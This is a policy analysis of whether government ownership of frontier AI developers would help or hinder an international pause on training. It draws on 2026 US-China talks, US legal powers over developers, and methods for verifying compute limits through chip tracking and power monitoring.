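# Would state-owned AI developers make an international pause agreement easier or harder?

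## What would state ownership and a pause agreement involve, and where do both stand?

In a pause agreement, states agree to stop or cap the training of the most advanced AI systems, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. A state-owned developer is an organization that trains advanced AI and in which a government owns enough to direct its decisions. As of December 2026, no pause agreement exists. Private companies in the United States build the most capable systems, and Chinese rivals are some months behind. In 2026, politicians in Washington began to discuss buying stakes in the American companies, and some of those companies' leaders asked for a slower pace.

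People disagree about whether public ownership would help or hinder a pause. Some think it would help, because a government that controls a developer can order it to stop and let foreign inspectors check that it has. Others think a government that draws revenue and prestige from a developer will not want to stop it, and that rival governments will doubt its claim to have done so. Both views can be right about different kinds of ownership, so the effect depends largely on which kind a government buys.

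### Training runs and computing power

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. A frontier training run produces a model at or beyond the current limit of capability. Engineers measure a run's size in arithmetic operations, which they commonly estimate as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Falcon 180B, which a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Developers seldom publish such figures for their best models, but outside estimates for the frontier runs of 2025 range from around 10^25 to several times 10^26.

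Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real run. At the lower rate, one chip would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand chips would need about a month and draw about 150 megawatts. Most proposals for a pause therefore target chips and data centers, which are expensive, scarce and hard to hide, although checking what the chips in a known building are doing is harder.

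Computing power is only a proxy for capability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that capping it even below today's usual levels would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms keep increasing the capability developers get from the same amount of computation. "Pause" is therefore an imprecise term for most of these proposals.

### How far a government can reach into a developer

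Under ordinary regulation, the company stays private and the government sets rules for it. Those rules may even let the regulator forbid a training run, but the regulator remains outside the company. It depends heavily on what the company reports, and the company can take it to court.

A government can also combine controls, an approach known as soft nationalization. If it vets a developer's staff, buys much of its output for the military, dictates its security arrangements and decides which foreigners it may sell to, it gains a great deal of influence without buying any shares. Forms of nationalization that go further involve ownership. With a minority stake, the government holds some of the shares. With majority ownership, it can appoint the board and replace the management. In a government-run project, public employees and contractors do the work on a public budget, and there is no separate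 company for the government to direct. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Each step in that sequence gives the government more control, except the minority stake. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it money that Washington had already promised the company in grants. Intel described the holding as passive. The government got no board seat or special rights to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A security contract with a strict clause would have given Washington more say over what Intel does.

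Two months earlier, the same administration had struck nearly the opposite deal over Japan's Nippon Steel buying U.S. Steel. In return for allowing the purchase, it took a single "golden share" that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing plants but gives it no claim on the profits.

The word "ownership" covers both control rights and income rights. Control rights are the power to decide what a developer does, including whether it trains a model. Income rights are a claim on its profits or on the value of its shares. An ordinary majority shareholder has both, but a government can hold either one without the other, and the two deals provide an example of each.

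The argument that state ownership makes a pause easier depends only on control rights, because a government can shut down a developer's data center without sharing in its profits. The argument that ownership makes a pause harder depends on the government having a financial interest in the developer or gaining national prestige from being home to a leading one. A passive minority stake therefore looks like the worst arrangement for anyone who wants a pause, since it gives the government a reason to protect the developer's growth but no new power to stop it. A golden share with a veto over large training runs would give the government that power without adding a reason to protect growth.

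That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, a government that owns 5 percent of a developer may still have plenty of control over it in practice, but that control comes from regulation, contracts and export controls, not from the stake. Second, a government does not need to own its country's developers to want the prestige of their winning. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins," as ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anyone who blames ownership for a government's reluctance therefore has to show that it adds something to the existing rivalry.

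### What a pause agreement would contain

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Its 2025 proposal, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, calls for a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23. Anyone with a cluster of more than sixteen H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to register it and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. An international technical body would verify compliance. The parties would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits easier to evade.

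These limits are severe. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times the cap, and Falcon 180B's training was almost four times the cap. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about five years to reach it, which suggests how much margin MIRI wants against cheating. People could still use existing systems, however. This matters for a government with income rights, because such a pause would preserve much of a developer's current revenue and mainly reduce its expected growth, which largely determines the value of a fast-growing company's shares.

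The MIRI paper lists some conditions for ending such an agreement, including a consensus that there are working methods for aligning superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, discusses at length how a cap on training computation might end if the NATO countries and China had signed it but some weaker states had not. Finke also assumes, pessimistically, that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a state's reputation.

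Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of them contains a test for when the goal has been reached and the treaty can lapse. They deal mostly with the case in which one party wants to leave early.

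A pause agreement also needs a clause for raising the cap, since almost everyone who proposes a pause expects development to resume. Finke calls this a relaxation condition, and the cap goes up once the parties meet it. The candidates all have weaknesses. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedent, but developers who expect it to hold can spend the last year preparing to race. Requiring a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wants the cap to stay a reason for sabotage, and a period without accidents under a cap is poor evidence of what would happen without one. A council of experts could judge whether the danger has fallen, but governments may weigh the dangers differently and resent being overruled. The condition could also be the creation of a single global project, but that would take perhaps unprecedented coordination, and if the agreement required one particular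 state to join, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out.

Finke recommends postponing the difficult decision of when to relax the cap. The cap would run for five years, during which a new organization would draw up conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice.

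The four months are based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data center. If such a country acquired enough chips for a run at the cap, it would need a building to house them, and the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months. A signatory that learned of the project at the start would therefore have time to leave the agreement before the outsider caught up. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no such outsider existed.

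Under the scheme, the signatory governments decide whether to raise the cap, so it matters whether they own AI developers. Finke expects firms with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing the cap, whatever its purpose, and wants conditions robust enough to withstand those efforts. A government that owns such a firm would have money at stake and also a vote on the conditions. But ownership could also help on the first day of a pause, because the government could order its own firm to stop.

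### Who owns the developers

The United States government has discussed taking stakes in its leading AI developers but apparently has not bought any. On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that it might take equity in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Lichtenberg treated the remark as close to an endorsement of Senator Bernie Sanders's case for public ownership, made a few days earlier, though Sanders wanted a larger public share. Lichtenberg describes their motives as domestic, citing anger among Trump's own supporters about lost jobs and the power of a few technologists.

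Then in early July the idea came from inside the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which cited the Financial Times. A 5 percent stake would give the government a right to income but, on its own, almost no control. It would also spread the government's interest across the industry. A state with shares in all the leading developers loses whenever frontier training slows down anywhere in the country, while a state that owns part of only one can hope that the losses from a limit will fall on its rivals.

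None of these three suggestions has led to an announced federal shareholding in a frontier developer. The Intel purchase went through and remains the nearest American precedent, but Intel makes chips and does not train frontier models.

Some of China's major AI developers are privately owned, but the state still steers them. The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, and financed it from his fund's profits. Alibaba is a listed company with shareholders around the world. Since 2023, companies have had to file a chatbot with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. State funds also invest in promising developers. In 2021, a state-backed entity bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. In the terms set out above, this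 is soft nationalization with some golden shares, and it gives the state much more control than income.

The fully state-owned AI developers are in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which trained Falcon. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, chaired by the crown prince, in May 2025 to build data centers and Arabic-language models. Neither developer has led the field, and both rely on American chips that Washington can refuse to license for export. Their governments have the control rights on which the "easier" argument depends, but halting their work would barely slow frontier AI development. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm, has also bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, so a foreign government acquired income rights in American frontier developers before the American government did.

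### What governments have agreed

The most prominent recent calls for restraint have come from the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman said that OpenAI would ease off too. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," Altman wrote. But Amodei also warned, according to ABC News, that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. Companies can reverse such decisions at any time, and the decisions don't bind competitors. At the World Economic Forum in January, according to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said that they would favor a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

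The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, started AI talks hesitantly. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI but gave no date, and Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

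The two governments formalized the arrangement during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington at the end of that month. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the two official texts, which match almost word for word except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Neither text mentions training. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel.

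Chinese commentary before the November round was more ambitious about procedure. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), by 玉渊谭天, an account with ties to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It listed a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules on what each side must report and how fast, consequences for failing to report, and a role for more countries. A pause agreement would need most of these, but the list did not include a limit on training.

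In a speech in New York on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would let the United States and China compare methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that it included no commitment to slow development. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

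Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The best first-hand record is *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), the official Chinese account by 杨 and 王 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. It includes one sentence from Xi on AI, calling for better communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. In this account, neither leader mentions a cap on training or a system of inspection. Neither government appears to have published a separate account of a November dialogue session, so it is unclear how much of the planned agenda the officials covered.

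Bessent described a more definite result the next day. He told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Xinhua account does not mention the military agreement, and more than a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader deal on safety, but nothing in the Chinese record supports it, so it is safer to set that report aside.

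At most, these are promises to talk, to send warnings, and to keep a person involved when armed forces use AI. They don't limit how large a model either country may train. Other events that week pointed towards competition. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but their unfinished business appears to be import duty cuts and the fate of a tariff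 truce, based on AsiaOne's reporting.

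## Can a government halt a developer it owns more surely than one it regulates?

If the United States and China agreed to cap frontier training runs, each would have to make its own developers comply. Beijing would probably find this easy, whoever owned the companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a privately controlled payments company, two days before what would have been the largest share sale in history. Washington would find it harder, because American developers are private and can sue. It could use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, ask Congress for a new one, or acquire the companies and give the order as their owner.

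### The case for ownership

A government that owns a developer can order it to shut down a training run and replace anyone who refuses. It needs no new statute to do so, whereas a regulator has to find a law that permits the order and, if the company sues, defend its reasons to a judge.

Private directors owe duties to shareholders, who might sue a board that gave up its most valuable project at the government's request. A government that owns the whole company has no other shareholders who could sue. This advantage is fairly small. American courts seldom overrule a board's business judgment, and Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. The advantage also disappears if private investors keep some of the shares. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and in 2023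 a jury awarded their private shareholders $612 million over the decision to send the companies' profits to the Treasury.

Antitrust law provides a better argument for ownership. A developer that halts alone falls behind its rivals, so developers would rather halt together, but competitors who agree to restrict output risk breaking the Sherman Act. In September 2026, after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had spoken in favor of slowing down, chatbot subscribers sued both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported the subscribers' claim that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss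 safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Two months later the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered its question about a formal exemption opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

A single owner avoids this antitrust problem. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under the Sherman Act, because they are one enterprise. The same reasoning should cover two developers that belong entirely to one government, but it would not cover developers in which the government holds only small stakes. If Washington held 5 percent of each leading developer, as Altman reportedly suggested, the companies would still be competitors, and an agreement among them to halt would carry about as much antitrust risk as it does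 now.

People who want to nationalize or merge AI developers mostly have aims other than a pause. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. Readers took the column for a bailout plan, so Ackerman explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. Ackerman treats nationalization as a question of sovereignty, of who should hold power over AI, and wants the American left to become comfortable with taking industries from their owners. A government that seized the developers could halt training, but it might also want to use what it had seized.

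*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), comes closer to the question of a halt. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Merging the Western developers would leave the combined project with no Western rival to race, although teams inside it might still compete. Pooling their chips might also lengthen the American lead over China, leaving more time to pause later. But if the government had created the project to beat China, Forethought warns, slowing it at the crucial moment might become politically harder, even with the longer lead. A merger would therefore make a halt easier to carry out but might make the government less willing to order one. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because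 it concentrates power.

### What American law already allows

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can make a private developer act. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of what it considered a minor way around Fable's safeguards. The company obeyed the order while objecting that it lacked the fair and transparent statutory process such a power needs.

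The Commerce Department's letter required a license for any export or transfer of the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security knew of no precedent for one this broad. The order lasted eighteen days. Commerce withdrew it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

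No owner could have expected much faster compliance. But the order concerned access to finished models, and Anthropic did not mention any effect on training in its statement. Export law covers training only indirectly. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign engineer counts as an export even inside the United States, so a license requirement could disrupt a developer that employs many foreigners, but an all-American team could continue training. The order also bound only one company, and no court examined it. A developer facing a pause of several years would have much more to lose than eighteen days of sales, so the pause would need a legal basis that could survive a court challenge.

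The Defense Production Act is more promising. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defense. Its first title allows the government to have its own orders filled first and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary. Officials used the allocation power during the war to ration copper and aluminum between military and civilian production. A president who wanted to stop frontier training might try to ration advanced chips in the same way, by allocating none to runs above the cap.

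Nobody knows whether the courts would accept that. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Courts have also become suspicious of agencies that find vast powers in vague statutes, and the Supreme Court recently relied on that suspicion to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein was writing about an attempt to loosen limits on AI use, rather than to halt a developer. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop its ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein expected that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and ask a judge for a temporary block, which judges sometimes grant within days. But the threat alone may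 change a company's behavior.

The act's seventh title is less dramatic but may be more useful for a pause. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their large training runs, under an executive order since rescinded. It also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between private companies, which protects those companies from antitrust law, as Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. A joint halt might qualify, although Congress designed these agreements to help companies produce more. The government could also avoid the antitrust problem by separately ordering each developer to stop, since companies that obey an order have not made an agreement with each other.

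Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed for some weeks in late 2025, and Congress then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to use the act's funding to increase fuel production. This suggests that Congress renewed the act but doesn't prove it, since funding can remain available after the power to issue new orders expires. The section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing (2025). A lapse would therefore remove the power to ration chips but leave the antitrust protection for voluntary agreements in place.

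Emergency laws give the government a little more power to halt a private developer. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve foreign interests after declaring an emergency. Frontier developers have foreign investors and customers, so the government could interfere with much of their business, but the act is poorly suited to stopping a training run in Texas on chips the developer already owns. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 looks better suited to a shutdown. It allows the president to close or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency, and Bullock and colleagues think these might include computers and servers. They also think a president is unlikely to use this power.

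They conclude that existing powers can't support a full system for licensing AI development, and that such a system would almost certainly need new legislation. They wrote before the Fable order, which went further than most lawyers expected export controls to go. But the order doesn't overturn their conclusion, because Commerce stopped two products for less than three weeks and did not license anyone's training.

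### Why seizure does not avoid Congress

A president who lacks the power to halt a developer cannot simply seize it and halt it as its owner. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for Korea. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that a president can't take private property on such grounds without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In an opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the president acts against its will.

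Ackerman proposes confiscation under the Defense Production Act. A president who uses that act is at the strong end of Jackson's scale, as Hot Air's *Presidential power is limited but vast* (2020) pointed out, but only for what the act permits. The original act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. One surviving seizure power, in the military draft law, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. Its purpose is to keep the plant running, which is the opposite of what a pause requires. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, so confiscating the leading developers without payment would be unlawful even under a new statute. Paying for them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

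This weakens the claim that an owner needs no new law. A government that already owns a developer can order it to stop without one, but a government that wants to acquire an unwilling developer needs a law first. A Congress willing to nationalize the AI industry could instead pass a short law forbidding training runs above a certain size, which would cost far less and take effect sooner. The US government could also buy shares from willing sellers without a special statute, much as it did with Intel, but a company offering stock in return for political goodwill has little reason to give up control as well.

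Researchers who study soft nationalization expect the government to take only the kinds of control that national security seems to demand, because ownership would bring large legal and political difficulties, and the government could get the same degree of control more easily without it. The Fable order fits this theory well. Hegseth's threat fits it too, but is less encouraging for anyone who wants a pause, because the government was using its influence to get more out of a model. A government could use both tools to halt training, but having them doesn't mean it will want to do so.

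### What a company can halt by itself

Private developers can stop without a government order. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve security and alignment, which means making a model reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and as an experiment it will wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

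*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors are not bound by it. The estimate would probably be similar if the government owned Anthropic and had ordered the same delay. Stopping one developer achieves little while the others continue, so controlling a single company would help a pause much less than controlling the whole industry.

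Anthropic's delay illustrates an argument for private ownership made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He favors leaving advanced AI to companies that investors around the world can buy into, under government oversight. A project in such a company needs the consent of both the company and its host government, so either can stop it. Nationalization would leave only the government able to do so. Anthropic used its veto in November, and the US government used its own in June, against Anthropic's wishes.

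A private developer can also halt of its own accord, but how much that adds to safety depends on how likely the government is to order a halt. Suppose the government has a 50 percent chance of ordering one, and its order always works on a developer it owns but works only 80 percent of the time on a private one. Suppose also that the private developer has an independent 20 percent chance of halting of its own accord. The state-owned developer's chance of halting is then 50 percent, and the private one's is 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.2), or 52 percent, so private ownership is slightly safer. If the government has already committed itself to a halt, the chances are 100 percent for the state-owned developer and 84 percent for the private one, so state ownership is clearly better.

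These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who worry about different stages of the problem reach different answers. Before an agreement exists, a cautious company may stop when its government would not. Once a government has signed an agreement and means to keep it, the company's veto adds little and its ability to resist is a nuisance. Competition also weakens the veto, because a developer that halts alone loses customers, and most developers have not followed Anthropic's example.

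### Do governments control what they own?

The figure of 100 percent assumed that state-owned bodies obey the state, and research on pollution gives some reason to doubt this. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that provide the same service under the same American rules. It covered about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and nearly 4,300 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities. The statistical models controlled for factors such as facility size, earlier violations and state.

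The public facilities broke the rules more often. Relative to the average rate, public ownership was associated with a 9 percent higher chance that a plant or hospital was violating the Clean Air Act and a 20 percent higher chance that officials had classed it as a high-priority violator. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations, such as exceeding a limit on contaminants, and 29 percent more failures to test or report. The testing and reporting failures are probably better evidence about ownership, because a utility that draws from a dirty river may struggle to meet health standards under any owner, while testing on time is mostly up to the managers.

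The evidence on punishment was weaker. Public plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were about 20 percent less likely than private ones to be fined. They were also slightly less likely to receive any sanction, and public water utilities were slightly less likely to face formal enforcement, but neither difference was statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air pollution sample to all kinds of facilities, the gap in compliance was no longer significant either, perhaps because the public and private facilities then had too little in common.

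Konisky and Teodoro give a political explanation for the pattern. A private firm can often pass compliance costs on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. A regulator can threaten to close a private firm, but a fine on a public agency falls on the taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect, and agencies have allies who can get the rules changed. They discuss the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company that the federal government owns outright. The TVA resisted federal environmental law in order to finish the Tellico Dam and lost in court. Congress then exempted the dam, and the TVA finished it.

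This research does not directly test whether a president could stop a state-owned AI developer. Most of the public facilities belonged to towns and counties, while the rules came from Washington, so the owner and the regulator were different governments. The sample included only fifteen federal power plants. Complying with a pollution standard also takes years of spending and routine work, whereas halting training is one large and visible act. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky also warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatization. The findings matter more for how a pause would work in later years. If a state-owned developer had to answer to a separate AI regulator, the regulator would be trying to discipline a body with allies in the cabinet and little reason to fear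 a fine. The government would do better to give the order directly and dismiss managers who ignore it.

The US government has already paused dangerous research that it was funding. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. This required no new statute, because an agency can decide what to fund. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later made exceptions for ten of them, according to its director at the time, Francis Collins. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after writing a new review process for such work.

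The funding pause applied only to research the government funded. The White House asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily, but it had no power over those who refused or over laboratories abroad. This limit would matter more in AI, where private investors pay for nearly all frontier training, than it did in virology, where the government pays for much of the work. If Washington bought one developer and ordered it to stop, Google and other developers could keep training unless a law stopped them too, and such a law could also cover the developer Washington had bought.

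## Does state ownership make a halt easier for other countries to verify?

A government that has stopped its developers still has to convince other governments that it has done so. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear test, but a training run gives off no such signal, so foreign governments would depend mostly on satellites, inspectors, instruments and informants. State ownership would help a government open up its declared data centers. It would also help a dishonest government hide others, because the people who knew about them would work for the state and could go to prison for talking.

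Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give inspectors three tasks: making sure that known data centers obey the agreement, that new chips go only to those data centers, and that nobody is hiding chips made earlier. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small sites are hard to find and algorithmic progress will make ever smaller ones dangerous.

### Checking the data centers a government declares

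An agreement would probably begin with each government listing its data centers and the chips inside them. Inspectors could then visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says these measures could start at once because they require access to the buildings but no new technology. If the agreement required operators to switch the chips off, inspectors could check that too. But many chips would probably stay on to run existing models, and inspectors would have to distinguish this from training.

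The accounting would have to be very accurate. Ten thousand H100s running at a realistic speed perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day, so they would pass the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in three days. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of those chips' time over a year, the remaining 1 percent would still be enough for one forbidden run.

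Power meters could close much of that gap. In conventional training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and then exchange their results, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' questions produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter, separate from the chips, that can detect the rhythm even when an operator hides training among ordinary use. It caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise escaped detection over the first day about one time in seven, but it required 93 percent more computation to produce an equally good model.

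Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, or intercept the data passing between chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think engineers could add the devices this requires to existing data centers (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). The most precise version might need one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. As of 2025, engineers had not yet built or stress-tested much of the technology. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after a few years of serious effort (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

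A government that owns a data center can let inspectors in without anyone else's permission, while a private operator might refuse entry until officials get a warrant. The government can also move the chips to a few sites, keep one set of records and order its engineers to explain them. But a law can give inspectors access to private sites too, so ownership mainly saves time. It might not save any if the government bought only the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which would still own the data centers.

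### Tracking chips

Chips are easier to account for than buildings because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies supply the specialized memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could record each new chip and track it to a declared data center. Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable than searching for secret sites.

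The chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's survey of the largest data centers located only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

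Epoch relied on company documents, building permits and satellite images. Much of the paperwork exists because private companies have to deal with outsiders. Listed companies tell their shareholders how much they spend on data centers, and many others have lenders who want to know. A ministry, by contrast, can buy chips from a secret budget and put them in a building that needs no public permit. A state that owned every large cluster could give inspectors a complete register far more easily than one with hundreds of private owners, but inspectors would have fewer independent records to check it against. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore have intelligence agencies check that state projects are not getting chips through unofficial channels.

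Chips can also report roughly where they are by answering messages from servers around the world, because the length of the delay limits how far away a chip can be. The chip signs each answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) lists other controls that manufacturers could build into the hardware, including caps on computation and licenses that a chip needs to run. All of these measures depend on an honest manufacturer. A government that owned both the developer and the chipmaker could order them to cheat together, so owning the developer alone matters less here than owning the supply chain.

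### Searching for hidden sites

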